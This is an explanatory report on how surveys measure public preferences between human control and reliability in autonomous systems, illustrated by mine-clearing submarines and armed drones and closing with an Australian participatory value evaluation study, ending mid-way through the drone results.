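# Public preferences between human control and reliability in autonomous systems

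## Human control, reliability and the question of who wants which

An autonomous system is a machine that acts or decides with little or no human intervention. Self-driving cars, programs that screen job applications or select tax returns for inspection, and underwater vehicles that search for naval mines are all autonomous to some degree. Researchers who survey the public about such systems often ask about human control, meaning a person's power to approve, stop or change what the system does, and reliability, meaning how consistently the system does its task without failure. Most people would like plenty of both, but designers cannot always supply both, so it matters which one people would give up and whether the people who ask for control also ask for reliability. In 2023 a research team asked 1,980 Australians to act as designers with a limited budget to spend on a mine-clearing submarine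 and an armed drone.

Mine clearing is a convenient example because navies already leave part of the work to machines and the Pentagon publishes some of its test results.

### Degrees of control

Engineers sometimes reserve "automatic" for simple mechanical responses, "automated" for more complex machines that follow rules, and "autonomous" for machines with some ability to learn. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) found that these distinctions are unclear in practice, partly because a machine can be autonomous in one function and not in another. For example, a precision-guided bomb steers itself to a target that a person chose. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun picks out targets with motion detectors but cannot fire on its own.

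Human control also varies by stage in naval mine clearing. *HII and Thales Successfully Demonstrate Expeditionary PathMaster's Autonomous End-to-End MCM* (2026), a press release in Seapower Magazine, describes a complete mine-clearing system that the shipbuilder HII and the electronics company Thales demonstrated in November 2026. An unmanned vehicle searches the seabed by itself. Software then analyses the sonar images for likely mines, and human operators use it to classify and locate them. A remotely operated vehicle returns to identify each mine and provides the means to destroy it. Asking only whether the system is "under human control" misses these differences between stages.

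The best-known scale for a single function, such as the decision to detonate, is the ten-level one that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman reprints it in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) to criticise it. The table groups the ten levels and applies them to an imaginary vehicle that has found a suspected mine.

| What the person does | Levels | What happens to the suspected mine |
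|---|---|---|
| Decides without help | 1 | An operator studies the sonar picture and orders the detonation |
| Decides among the machine's suggestions | 2–4 | Software marks likely mines and an operator chooses which to destroy |
| Approves each action | 5 | The vehicle waits for a yes before it detonates |
| Can veto for a limited time | 6 | The vehicle detonates unless someone objects in time |
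| Learns of it afterwards, if at all | 7–9 | The vehicle detonates; a report follows always, on request, or only when the software is set to send one |
| Nothing | 10 | The vehicle detonates whatever anyone wants |

In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) offered Swiss respondents four levels of human control: a human decides alone, a human decides with AI assistance, the AI decides but a human can intervene, or the AI decides alone. A person who keeps the main authority to decide is "in the loop". A person who supervises and can step in is "on the loop". The European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems while they are in use, but Baumann and colleagues consider this requirement too general to settle how much control a given use needs.

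A system's formal level of human control can also overstate how much control a person actually has. Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American delegation to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which pointed out that an operator who only reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises little if any judgment. They therefore separate direct control, a person's ability to override the machine, from indirect control, the degree to which people can trust the machine's performance. Indirect control depends largely on design and testing before use, and is very close to reliability. A respondent who says "I want it under control" may mean either kind, so the interviewer has to find out which.

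### What reliability leaves out

The US standards agency NIST, in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), takes its definitions from an international technical specification. Reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Accuracy is closeness to the true values, and robustness is the ability to maintain performance when circumstances vary. The three properties can differ widely, as a real minehunter shows, although people use the words almost interchangeably in conversation.

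In May 2019, the US Navy tested Knifefish, an untethered submarine, near the entrance of Boston harbor. *Knifefish UUV*, a chapter in the fiscal 2019 annual report of the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reports that the submarine missed the Navy's reliability threshold. Hardware failures ended two of its sorties, and hardware and software faults delayed analysis of the sonar data. These failures do not measure how accurately Knifefish can tell a mine from a rock, and the testers had no data on that. They also could not judge its robustness, because the trials took place in waters much like those in which the developers had trained the software.

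Sensitivity, the share of real mines that a system detects, is narrower than accuracy. If 20 of 1,000 objects on the seabed are mines, software that labels every object a rock is right 980 times, which makes it 98% accurate, but its sensitivity is zero. More sensitive settings find more mines but usually raise more false alarms. The same system can both miss mines and report ones that aren't there. The analyst Ethan Connell told Military Times (2026) that the mine-detection equipment of the US Navy's littoral combat ships had both overcounted and undercounted mines in clear water off southern California.

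Availability, the share of time a system is ready for use, differs from reliability. Knifefish met its availability threshold but failed on reliability. The unmanned boat that sweeps mines for the littoral combat ships was available only 29% of the time, according to a 2022 report cited by Military Times. The test office still rated the system "not operationally suitable" in *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, part of its annual report for fiscal 2025.

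Some researchers use "reliability" more broadly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides it into consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how much harm its failures do). To measure consistency, the researchers run each task several times, call the share of successful runs *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over the tasks. Two minehunters that each find 90% of mines can therefore differ in consistency. If one always finds nine of ten types and always misses the tenth, *p* is 1 or 0 for every type and its consistency is 1. If the other finds any given mine nine times in ten, its consistency is (0.8)² = 0.64. The difference matters because a commander can send divers after the type that the first vehicle misses, but has no such remedy when the misses could be of any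 type. Across 15 language models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

The broad sense of reliability is difficult to use in a questionnaire. For systems that act on the outside world, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, also includes "governability", which is hard to distinguish from human control. If reliability includes control, researchers cannot sensibly ask people to choose between the two. The narrow sense, consistent work without failure, avoids this problem if researchers also state what they measured in each study, such as battery life, error rate or missions completed.

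### When the two compete

Human control and reliability conflict most plainly over money. An operator's working hours and a communication link come out of the same budget as a spare battery, and they can also drain the battery. Knifefish communicates by a satellite modem that works only at the surface. If a vehicle built that way needed permission before each detonation, it would have to stop work, surface, wait for an answer and go back down, using time and battery charge for every mine.

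Sometimes there is no time to ask a person before an autonomous system acts. Shneiderman's examples are airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and defensive weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) adds high-speed trading programs, which could destabilise a market before any trader reacts, making the trader's authority over them useless.

Human supervisors also make mistakes. People find it hard to stay alert when a machine seldom requires intervention, and they tend to accept its output even when it is wrong, which is known as automation bias. They can also overrule a machine that was right. Designers sometimes take control away from people to prevent such mistakes. On some aircraft, for example, the pilot cannot reverse the engines' thrust until a sensor in the landing gear detects that the plane is on the ground. Whether supervisors correct more errors than they introduce depends on the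 task and has to be measured.

Control can also make up for poor reliability. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a person who reviews each output can catch errors, so a program that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own. Some people who ask for control may therefore want it only because they doubt the machine, while others may want a human to decide however reliable the machine is.

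### Shneiderman's two dimensions

On the ten-level ladder, each step towards automation is a step away from human control. Shneiderman rejects this trade-off and draws automation and human control as two separate axes, so a design can be high on both, low on both, or high on only one. He illustrates this with a hospital pump for pain medication. A plain drip that delivers a fixed dose is low on both. A pump that sets the dose from body sensors is highly automated but gives the patient no control, and the sensors cannot assess how much pain the patient feels. A trigger that the patient squeezes gives control with little automation, but needs a lockout of six to ten minutes to prevent overdoses. His preferred design keeps the trigger, lets software adjust the dose to the patient and the disease, and has a control center monitor hundreds of pumps.

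Shneiderman's argument against the ladder is persuasive, but it proves less about reliability, because his axes are automation and control. He expects good designs to be reliable, and heavy automation does not guarantee that. One of his examples of excessive automation, the Boeing 737 MAX, was short of both reliability and human control, since its automatic flight-control system depended on a single sensor and its pilots had not been trained to override it.

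In Shneiderman's successful examples, control and automation are both high because they apply to different functions. An elevator passenger chooses the floor, and the machinery handles the doors and brakes, much as in the mine-clearing chain, where the vehicle searches and people classify. When both would have to apply to the same act in the same second, the designer must still choose between them. Shneiderman allows for this, saying that high control with high automation is the goal "often, but not always". *Human-controllable AI* omits that qualification and presents the combination as the ideal. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a later overview, is closer to his view and treats the choice as dependent on context. Shneiderman also concedes that nobody yet has objective measures of the levels of control and autonomy.

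Whether control and reliability trade off depends on a system's design and price. A clumsy design may have room to improve on both. Once the designers have made the cheap improvements, more of one means less of the other, and the public's preferences start to matter.

### One hundred people, counted twice

Suppose a survey finds that 50 people in 100 want more reliability from a minehunting submarine and 50 want more human control. Two very different populations could produce this result, so it doesn't show that the public wants both equally.

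| | Overlapping population | Split population |
|---|---|---|
| Want both | 40 | 10 |
| Want only reliability | 10 | 40 |
| Want only control | 10 | 40 |
| Want neither | 40 | 10 |
| **Total wanting reliability** | **50** | **50** |
| **Total wanting control** | **50** | **50** |

The four upper rows show the joint distribution, which is how many people want both features, only one, or neither. A survey that gives each feature's average separately reports only the totals below them. Readers can calculate the totals from the joint distribution, but not the reverse.

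The two populations differ in the correlation between the two wishes. For yes-or-no answers, this correlation equals the share of people who want both minus the share expected if the wishes were unrelated, all divided by a scaling term. When half the people hold each wish, the expected share is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the scaling term is √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.25. The correlation is therefore (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.25 = +0.6 in the overlapping population and (0.10 − 0.25) / 0.25 = −0.6 in the split population.

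The totals for each preference set some limits on how many people can want both. If 80 out of 100 people want reliability and 70 want control, at least 50 must want both, because only 20 people don't want reliability. But if 50 want each, the number who want both could be anything from 0 to 50.

The difference between the two populations matters to a designer, although the averages don't show it. Suppose the budget covers better reliability or more control, but not both, and the designer picks reliability. In the overlapping population, 10 people who wanted something would get none of it, compared with 40 in the split population.

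People in the overlapping population disagree mostly about how much to spend. Forty would pay to improve the submarine in both respects, and 40 see no need for either improvement or object to the whole project, which is a different answer and needs its own question. If there isn't enough money for both improvements, the designer still has to ask the 40 who want both which one they would drop, since the table doesn't show that.

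The split population contains two camps of 40, and a compromise that gives each camp half of what it wants may please neither. With a product that people buy for themselves, such as a car, a manufacturer can offer two versions or a setting. But a navy builds one kind of submarine on behalf of everybody, so if it leaves out either the extra control or the extra reliability, one camp gets nothing it asked for.

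## Choosing a survey question that makes people choose

To learn whether the same people value both human control and reliability or different people value each, a researcher has to ask every respondent about both features and what they would give up. Few survey questions do both, and the cheapest and most common kind, the rating question, lets people avoid giving up anything.

### Rating questions

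A rating question asks respondents how important a feature is, usually on a five-point scale, and lets them call every feature important. Holm, Ploug and colleagues (2023) asked 643 Danish adults such questions in *Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts*. For each of eight decisions that an AI system might make or help make about them, respondents rated five statements from 1 (completely agree that this is important) to 5 (completely disagree). Two of the statements, "A human being is responsible for the decision" and "The system performs at least as well as a human decision-maker", come close to human control and reliability. The table gives the average ratings, with lower numbers meaning more important.

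| Decision | A human is responsible | Performs at least as well as a human |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 1.36 | 1.57 |
| Police investigation of a burglary | 1.51 | 1.72 |
| Ambulance dispatch | 1.59 | 1.63 |
| Early retirement pension | 1.61 | 1.69 |
| Nursery place | 1.71 | 1.74 |
| Consumer loan | 1.76 | 1.73 |
| Car insurance premium | 1.79 | 1.68 |
| Parking ticket | 1.90 | 1.80 |

Every average shows stronger agreement than a rating of 2 ("agree"), and the two columns never differ by more than 0.21. The averages also limit how many people can have given a rating other than agreement. For medical diagnosis, the average for human responsibility is 0.36 above the lowest possible score. Each person who did not agree gave a rating at least 2 above that score, so at most 18% did not agree. The same calculation for performance gives at most 28.5%. Excluding "don't know" answers, at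 least 53% of respondents must therefore have agreed with both statements.

Since the same people rate both features, their ratings yield a joint distribution of a kind. But most respondents say they want both, and their ratings don't show which feature they would give up. Holm and colleagues say their design cannot be used to study trade-offs, and they recommend choice experiments for that.

The ratings also look more like a general wish for protection than a preference for people over machines. Holm and colleagues added up each person's five ratings and found that the features mattered more to people who expected AI to harm society, and also to people who distrusted the human decision-makers in that field. The paper concludes that Danes want a human to make the final decision, but the statement they rated was about responsibility, and a person can be responsible for a decision without making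 it, as a hospital director can be for a diagnosis they never saw.

However, rating questions are quick to answer. Each Danish respondent gave forty of these ratings in one online questionnaire, and on average they rated human responsibility as more important for a diagnosis than for a parking ticket.

### A single scale with two ends

On an either-or scale, respondents mark their position between two good things placed at opposite ends. Isbanner, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues (2022), in *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services*, used both this format and ratings in their AVA-AI survey of Australians in March 2020, and the two formats produced very different results.

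In the rating part, people judged how important seven attributes of an AI system were in each of four scenarios: diagnosing from a medical test, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, processing a claim for unemployment benefit, and advising carers about payments. Accuracy was rated most important in all four, with averages between 1.49 and 1.61 on a scale where 1 meant "extremely important". Human contact averaged between 1.78 and 1.88.

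A final question, put to about 2,000 of the respondents, had "Quicker, more convenient, more accurate health and social services" at one end and "More human contact and discretion in health and social services" at the other. Only 20.3% leaned towards the quicker, more accurate services, while 52% leaned towards human contact and discretion and 27.7% chose the middle.

The paper's abstract reports this result as "4 in 5 Australians" valuing human contact and discretion more, which counts everyone in the middle as preferring humans. The conclusion correctly states that only 1 in 5 valued speed, accuracy and convenience more. The printed average, 3.38, also lies outside its own confidence interval of 3.41 to 3.54. The percentages give an average of 3.48.

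Isbanner and colleagues infer that people would not give up human support in exchange for accuracy. Their question can't show this, because it combines accuracy with speed and convenience, and combines discretion, which is close to human control, with contact, which is not. For example, one patient might value accuracy at 4 points and a chat with the nurse at 6, while another values accuracy at 4 and a doctor's power to overrule the machine at 6. If neither values anything else, both lean towards the human end by 6 to 4, but the first would give up the doctor's discretion for accuracy and the second would not. The question also doesn't specify how much more accurate the services would be.

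A cleaner scale, with reliability alone at one end and human control alone at the other, would still record only how much more someone wants one than the other. Someone who wants both badly and someone who cares about neither may both mark the middle. If they did, 80 people in the overlapping population of 100 described earlier would mark the middle, compared with only 20 in the split population, so a crowded middle suggests overlap. To separate "both" from "neither", the researcher can add a rating question and cross-tabulate the answers. The AVA-AI respondents who saw the final question had answered both kinds of question, but Isbanner and colleagues report the results separately.

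### Scenario experiments

The details in a question can greatly change people's answers. In the AVA-AI survey, 60.3% supported the development of AI in general, but support fell to between 27% and 42.3% for six specific uses whose descriptions included a drawback, such as doctors losing their skills. Everyone read the same six descriptions, so the survey doesn't show how much higher support would have been if a drawback had been milder.

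A scenario experiment, often called a vignette experiment, solves this by asking respondents to rate short descriptions whose details vary at random. Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, used one to study whether Hungarians would donate their social media data to researchers. The descriptions varied in five respects, including the payment and the time needed, which made 4 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 192 combinations. Kmetty and Stefkovics divided these into 16 packs of 12 and gave each of 1,000 respondents one pack, so about 60 people rated each combination.

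Descriptions of a minehunter might vary in the share of mines the vehicle finds and in whether an operator must approve each detonation. The researcher could then estimate how much each feature raises the average rating, and whether the effect of one depends on the other. If operator approval raises the rating by three points when the vehicle finds 80% of mines but not when it finds 99%, people want control to make up for an unreliable machine. If approval raises the rating equally in both cases, they want a human to decide however reliable the machine is.

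The joint distribution is harder to estimate. If each person rates only one scenario, the survey yields only averages. Asking each person to rate a dozen gives a rough estimate of what that person cares about, although a generous respondent can still give every scenario a nine. Large samples are common. For example, *A comprehensive overview of a large-scale survey on inequality perceptions*, which documents an Italian survey, reports 2,000 respondents for each experiment.

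### Conjoint experiments

In most conjoint experiments, respondents see two systems side by side in a table and must choose one, then do the same with a new pair. Economists usually call this a discrete choice experiment. *The role of sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening* describes a typical one, in which people compared two unnamed screening tests that differed in six attributes, such as cancer deaths and complications, each with three levels. That makes 3⁶ = 729 possible tests, too many to show, so the researchers used 32 pairs and gave each participant eight. They added a ninth pair, in which one test was plainly better, to check the quality of the answers. Participants could not reject both tests. In a survey about weapons, this design would force people who oppose such weapons altogether to choose one anyway, and their choices would look like support for it.

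Researchers use the choices to estimate part-worths, the amounts by which each feature raises or lowers people's liking for a system. In the standard model, a system's value *V* is the sum of its part-worths. Choices also depend partly on chance, so people are more likely to choose the system with the higher value but don't always do so. The probability that someone chooses system A over system B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*V*<sub>A</sub> − *V*<sub>B</sub>)).

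Suppose, using invented numbers, that operator approval has a part-worth of 0.8 and each percentage point of mines found has a part-worth of 0.1. Approval is then worth 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 percentage points of mines found, an exchange rate that no rating question can yield. A vehicle that needs approval and finds 90% of mines scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 higher than one that needs no approval and finds 95%, so people should choose it about 57% of the time.

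An average part-worth can hide a split population, just as an average rating can. The 0.8 for approval could mean that everybody has a part-worth of 0.8, or that half have 1.6 and half have zero. Researchers can check for a split with a model that lets part-worths vary and correlate across people, or with latent class analysis, which groups respondents with similar patterns of answers. A person can care strongly about both features in a conjoint experiment, so a positive correlation between the two part-worths would suggest that people who care more about one feature also tend to care more about the other.

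Such models need a lot of data. *The Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) tool* notes that choice experiments get so little information from each participant that they need hundreds or thousands of people, and often can't produce values for small subgroups. *What attributes should be included in a discrete choice experiment* reviewed 72 health studies and found an average sample size of 299. That may be enough to estimate average part-worths, but it is small for estimating a joint distribution.

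An alternative is to ask people directly how much weight they give each improvement. *Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE)* (Boxebeld, Mouter and van Exel, 2023) compares several choice methods with swing weighting, in which respondents rank a set of improvements and then give each one points for importance. Methods like swing weighting can produce a set of values for each respondent, but respondents don't have to give anything up to award the points.

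### Budget tasks

In a budget task, respondents see all the options at once, each with a price, and buy a combination that fits within the budget. The best-developed version is participatory value evaluation, which the 2023 Australian study used. Its inventors wanted an alternative to cost-benefit analysis, which values public projects by what individuals would pay for them privately. In *An introduction to Participatory Value Evaluation* (2019), Mouter, Koster and Dekker argue that people may want something different as citizens from what they buy as consumers. For instance, Californians voted overwhelmingly to ban battery eggs while these were the eggs they bought most.

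The first application concerned flood protection along the Dutch river Waal. About 2,900 people took part. In one version, they had a fixed budget of €700 million. At each of four places, they chose between only strengthening the dikes and a more expensive plan that also gave the river room to flood safely. They could spend any remaining money on six other projects or save it for the next year. Another version let them raise or lower taxes. Participants could also hand the decision to an expert, and about 20% delegated their choice in some form. That option is worth copying in surveys on subjects as technical as sonar.

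Most participants who decided for themselves chose the more expensive plan at all four places. Participants also had to explain their choices in writing, and some gave reasons that the researchers had not listed among the plan's effects, such as its appearance. *The economics of participatory value evaluation*, by Dekker, Koster and Mouter, develops the theory for turning such choices into estimates of public benefit.

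Mouter, Hernandez and Itten (2021) explain the general procedure with a small example in *Public participation in crisis policymaking*. A government has €20 million and four policies that cost €5, €10, €15 and €20 million. Participants see the policies, their effects and the budget, then recommend which to fund and give their reasons. Only seven of the sixteen possible combinations fit the budget, including funding nothing. Someone who most wants the €10 million and €15 million policies has to drop one. Choosing the €20 million policy means giving up the €5 million and €15 million policies, which would have fit the budget together.

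The limit can be something other than money. When 30,000 Dutch people advised their government on relaxing the first COVID-19 lockdown, they had to keep the extra pressure on the health service under 50%. The researchers estimated that participants gave the same weight to preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 as to preventing 168 among people over 70. To estimate trade-offs like this, researchers have to randomly vary the options' effects between participants. If everyone sees the same options, each using the same share of the limit, researchers learn only how many people chose each combination, and their reasons.

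That count still shows the joint distribution directly, but only for the prices and budget offered. A person who wants both features but can afford only one makes the same choice as a person who wants only one, so a tight budget can make people who want both look like two separate groups. One way to fix this is to repeat the task with the same people and a larger budget. Those who then add the missing feature wanted both from the start, and their first purchase shows which one they put first.

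Budget tasks take a lot of work to prepare because every option needs a believable price and believable effects. For the lockdown study, the researchers consulted ministries and epidemiologists and tested the task on 80 people. Boxebeld and colleagues add that the method needs more participants than a conjoint experiment for the same precision, because each person makes only one set of choices. They also say that seeing everything at once may be mentally taxing. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) describes a simpler variant, in which residents of a Dutch municipality divided 100 points among six energy policies.

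A budget doesn't guarantee that people think about costs. *How to build a campfire?* (2026) found that in a task about heating in Utrecht, ideals such as freedom of choice and togetherness seemed to outweigh cost concerns. Advocates say the format resembles the decisions policymakers face, but Boxebeld and colleagues noted in 2023 that nobody had tested whether participants or policymakers experience it that way. Mouter, a co-author of that review and of both the flood and lockdown papers, holds shares in a company that sells the method.

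### Do people do what they say?

Respondents do not have to pay for the submarine they design or rely on it to get through a minefield, so their choices may show hypothetical bias. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, define this bias as the error that arises when researchers collect choices in a hypothetical setting instead of a more realistic one. The largest body of evidence comes from surveys that ask people what they would pay for something. Statistical summaries of these surveys suggest that people overstate the amount by a factor of 1.2 to 3.13.

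The evidence for conjoint experiments is thinner and more mixed. Haghani and colleagues reviewed 57 articles that compared hypothetical choices with real or more realistic ones. Health studies often found negligible bias, consumer and transport studies usually found significant bias, and the results of environmental studies conflicted. Many studies found bias in totals, such as how much people would pay overall or how many would take up an offer, but not in the rate at which people traded one feature for another. A survey's estimate of how many missed mines people would accept in exchange for operator approval may therefore be more trustworthy than its estimate of how many people would support building the submarine.

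Stated preferences for human control may be more prone to bias than those for reliability, because human control sounds more virtuous. In one experiment in the review, people's hypothetical choices differed from their choices with real money when they could give to a wildlife campaign, but not when the choice was about a voucher. The experimenters suggested that people enjoy seeing themselves as good. Insisting that a human decide before a weapon fires could have the same appeal, though this is an analogy and not a finding about autonomous systems.

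Nine months after the scenario experiment, Kmetty and Stefkovics invited the same participants to actually donate their data. Of the 769 eligible participants, 62% consented and 21% donated. The correlation between stated willingness and actual donation was only 0.28. Attitudes better predicted stated willingness, while demographic characteristics better predicted actual donation, so the survey would have misled anyone using it to learn who donates and why. Kmetty and Stefkovics report that other validation studies found that agreement between stated and actual behaviour ranged from good to very weak.

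Donating data takes effort, however, and many people gave up during the upload. A navy's choice of submarine requires nothing of individual citizens, so the closest real-world counterpart is a vote. The evidence from votes is more encouraging. *International climate adaptation assistance*, a Swiss study, cites validation work in which conjoint experiments closely reproduced the results of popular votes.

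People also seem to answer more truthfully when they believe the survey may influence policy. Mouter and colleagues argue in the flood-protection paper that this favors budget tasks, because people are more easily convinced that a government will use their advice on public spending than that it will act on what they say they would pay themselves. This is plausible, but they do not test it. Researchers can at least tell respondents truthfully who will read the results.

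### Matching the format to the purpose

| What the researcher wants to know | Format | Does it show who wants both? |
|---|---|---|
| Which features matter at all, and in which uses | Rating question | Yes, but nearly everyone may want both |
| Which way people lean, in a few seconds | Either-or scale with a single feature at each end | No, it mixes "both" with "neither" |
| Whether people want control only when the machine is poor | Scenario experiment | Roughly, if each person rates several scenarios |
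| How much accuracy people would give up for human approval | Conjoint experiment | Yes, with a large sample and a model of differences between people |
| What people would buy for one shared system, and why | Budget task | Yes, at the prices and budget on offer |

Someone who can afford only one short survey could ask people to rate reliability and human control separately, then ask which they would keep if they could have only one. The ratings roughly separate people who want both from people who want neither, and the forced choice shows which one the people who want both would give up. These questions don't measure how much reliability people would trade for human control, so a designer who has to decide how many more missed mines to accept in exchange for requiring an operator's approval still needs a conjoint experiment.

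## The Australian study of a minesweeping submarine and an armed drone

In *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024) asked 1,980 Australians to choose improvements for two machines, a submarine that clears naval mines and a drone that drops bombs. Both could already do their jobs without a person. Participants could add features such as spare batteries or a requirement to ask an operator first, but every feature had a price, and the budget covered at most about a quarter of what was on offer. The study was the first to use this method, called participatory value evaluation, in Australia and the first to use it to design military technology. One of the researchers, Niek Mouter, is a co-inventor of the method.

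The survey ran from 13 March to 22 May 2023. The researchers recruited from an online panel, Dynata, and aimed for a sample that matched the Australian population in age, gender and education. To correct the remaining mismatches, they sorted people into 42 strata (two genders, seven age bands and three levels of education) and weighted each stratum by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. The lead author's university, UNSW Canberra (2023), also published a link to the survey and invited every Australian to take it. The paper mentions only the panel, so presumably these volunteers are not among the 1,980 respondents.

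The Australian government funded the study through Trusted Autonomous Systems, a defence research centre. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *First Defence Cooperative Research Centre Formed* (2017), the government planned to invest $50 million in the centre over seven years, and the arms companies BAE Systems, Thales and Lockheed Martin were to lead its first three projects. A centre that develops autonomous systems benefits when the public accepts them, and UNSW Canberra gave societal acceptance as one reason to design with ethical values in mind in its announcement. The researchers state that their views are their own. The funding is no reason to doubt their counts, but it is a reason to look closely at how they framed the tasks. For example, neither task let participants reject the machine, and anyone who bought nothing got the fully autonomous version.

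### Who chose the features and the prices

Most of the material for the survey came from a two-hour online session with 17 people, which Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues (2023) describe in *Value Sensitive Design Meets Participatory Value Evaluation for Autonomous Systems in Defence*. Five were engineers, four were lawyers, three were ethicists and five had other backgrounds. They wrote on a shared whiteboard under fruit and animal pseudonyms, so that rank and personality would have less influence. They listed threats to Australia, named autonomous systems that might counter them, and worked out what each system would need to respect the values they cared about.

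They spent most of their time on drones that plant trees, drones that drop bombs, and a vessel that counters mines. The researchers kept the last two because the session had produced enough material on both, and because one is offensive and the other defensive.

The researchers wrote some of the design requirements themselves, and some of the session's ideas did not make it into the survey. For example, the 17 participants wanted the mine vessel to protect marine life, but no feature does this. Serving members of the Australian Defence Force had no say in the features, because including them would have delayed ethics approval until after the funding ran out.

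The budget was fictional. A meter on the screen moved from green through orange to red as costs rose, and participants could not submit a design that cost too much. Specialists in autonomous systems advised on the prices to keep them realistic. But neither paper mentions randomly varying the prices or what the features did, so the results can't show how much battery life people would give up for an operator's permission.

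### The submarine

The standard submarine detonates a mine by itself if it has detected it with 99% confidence. Participants could improve the submarine with four sliders, which added batteries for reliability, added sonar sensors for sensitivity, raised the share of parts from Australia and its allies for national self-sufficiency, and gave people more control. The first of each slider's four positions left the submarine unchanged. According to the invitation page, *autonomous systems study*, this task was expected to take ten minutes and the drone task five.

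| Position of the human control slider | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| 1. Fully autonomous | 31% |
| 2. Needs permission when less than 99% certain | 61% |
| 3. Always needs permission | 6% |
| 4. Needs permission, and a person monitors it every hour | 1% |

Most participants (68%) moved the slider for human control, but more moved the ones for sensors (78%) and Australian parts (76%). Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe human control as the value that participants increased least often.

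The popular second position is a very mild form of control. The submarine refers doubtful objects to an operator but, like the standard model, still detonates by itself at 99% certainty. 92% of participants were willing to let it detonate by itself at that level, and only 7% wanted an operator consulted every time.

The researchers ran a latent class analysis to see which choices went together. They tried between one and six groups of people and picked the number with the lowest Bayesian information criterion, *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*, where *L* is the likelihood of the data under the model, *k* is the number of parameters and *n* is the number of people. An extra group lowers the criterion only if it improves the fit enough to offset the parameters it adds. Four groups scored 14,833, lower than three (15,017) or five (14,899).

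The group names in the table are descriptive labels. The first four rows give average slider positions, where 0% means unchanged and 100% means the maximum.

| | Mixed group (69% of people) | Battery group (15%) | Permission group (8%) | Unchanged group (9%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries (reliability) | 30% | 69% | 16% | 1% |
| Human control | 27% | 8% | 71% | 2% |
| Sensors (sensitivity) | 40% | 38% | 17% | 3% |
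| Australian parts | 43% | 28% | 18% | 1% |
| *Support autonomous targeting* | 55% | 65% | 33% | 44% |
| *Oppose it* | 33% | 24% | 54% | 33% |
| *Don't know* | 11% | 11% | 13% | 23% |

One step on a slider is worth about 33%. The typical participant, in the mixed group, therefore moved each slider by roughly one step. The battery group took two steps on batteries and hardly touched human control. The permission group took about two steps on human control, enough for the submarine to ask every time. (The paper's text puts this group's score at 68%, slightly below the 71% in its table.)

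The battery group moved its four sliders a total of 143 percentage points, about as far as the mixed group's 140. It set the battery slider 39 points higher than the mixed group did, and offset this mostly by setting human control 19 points lower and Australian parts 15 points lower. A tight budget can put people who want both batteries and human control into different groups, so the groups alone don't show whether the two preferences conflict.

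The researchers suggest that people in the unchanged group may have had trouble moving the sliders, may have wanted none of the features, or may not have taken the survey seriously. This group accounts for about 9 percentage points of the 31% of participants who added no human control, and its members added almost nothing else either. Among participants who improved the submarine at all, about three-quarters added some human control.

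Before the design tasks, the researchers asked everyone whether they supported developing technologies that can detect and strike a target. In the battery group, 65% supported this and a quarter opposed it, while 33% of the permission group supported it, so people's answers were only loosely related to their group. The only other answer that helped predict a person's group was whether they would support a son or daughter joining the military. Age, gender, education and region did not help.

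### What "reliability" meant

The finding that 15% of people put reliability first is based on a single feature, extra batteries. These fit the narrow definition of reliability because they help the submarine finish its task without stopping, but they do not improve its decisions, such as whether an object is a rock or a mine.

Of the available options, sensors came closest to offering better decisions, and the battery group bought about as many of them as the mixed group did (38% against 40%). The battery group differed in its wish for endurance. Some of its members may also trust an accurate machine more than a human operator, but the survey can't show this because nobody could buy a machine with a stated, lower rate of wrong decisions. The submarine's 99% threshold and the drone's record of accurate strikes were the same for everyone.

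This limits how far the result applies to other autonomous systems. In medicine or hiring, people who ask for a reliable system usually mean one that gets the answer right. A preference for reliable batteries over a requirement for human permission is weak evidence of whether patients would accept an accurate diagnosis that no doctor had checked.

### The drone

The standard drone finds and strikes targets by itself, and participants read that it had hit the intended target in 98% of cases. They could buy any of seven features that fitted the budget, rather than setting sliders as before. The latent class analysis sorted participants into three groups, which this report again gives descriptive labels.

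| | Everyone | No-operator group (58%) | Emergency group (23%) | Operator group (19%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video recordings of bombings | 40% | 42% | 34% | 38% |
| Emergency communication system | 39% | 28% | 100% | 0% |
| Spare battery power | 32% | 45% | 0% | 29% |
| Human-assisted decisions | 28% | 0% | 42% | 99% |
| Geographical restriction | 26% | 30% | 16% | 23% |
| Clasp for spreading seed | 18% | 25% | 0% | 18% |
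| Swarm mode | 10% | 16% | 3% | 0% |
| *Support autonomous targeting* | 54% | 59% | 49% | 46% |

Human-assisted decisions were about as popular as the average feature, with 28% of participants buying them. The shares for the seven features add up to 193%, which means that the average participant bought only 1.9 features and the average share was about 28%. The 72% who did not buy human-assisted decisions did not necessarily want the drone to choose its own targets. The data don't distinguish someone who ranked the feature third and ran out of money from someone who thought a human operator would only get in the way. Similarly, the 60% who did not buy filming of the bombings were not necessarily against it.

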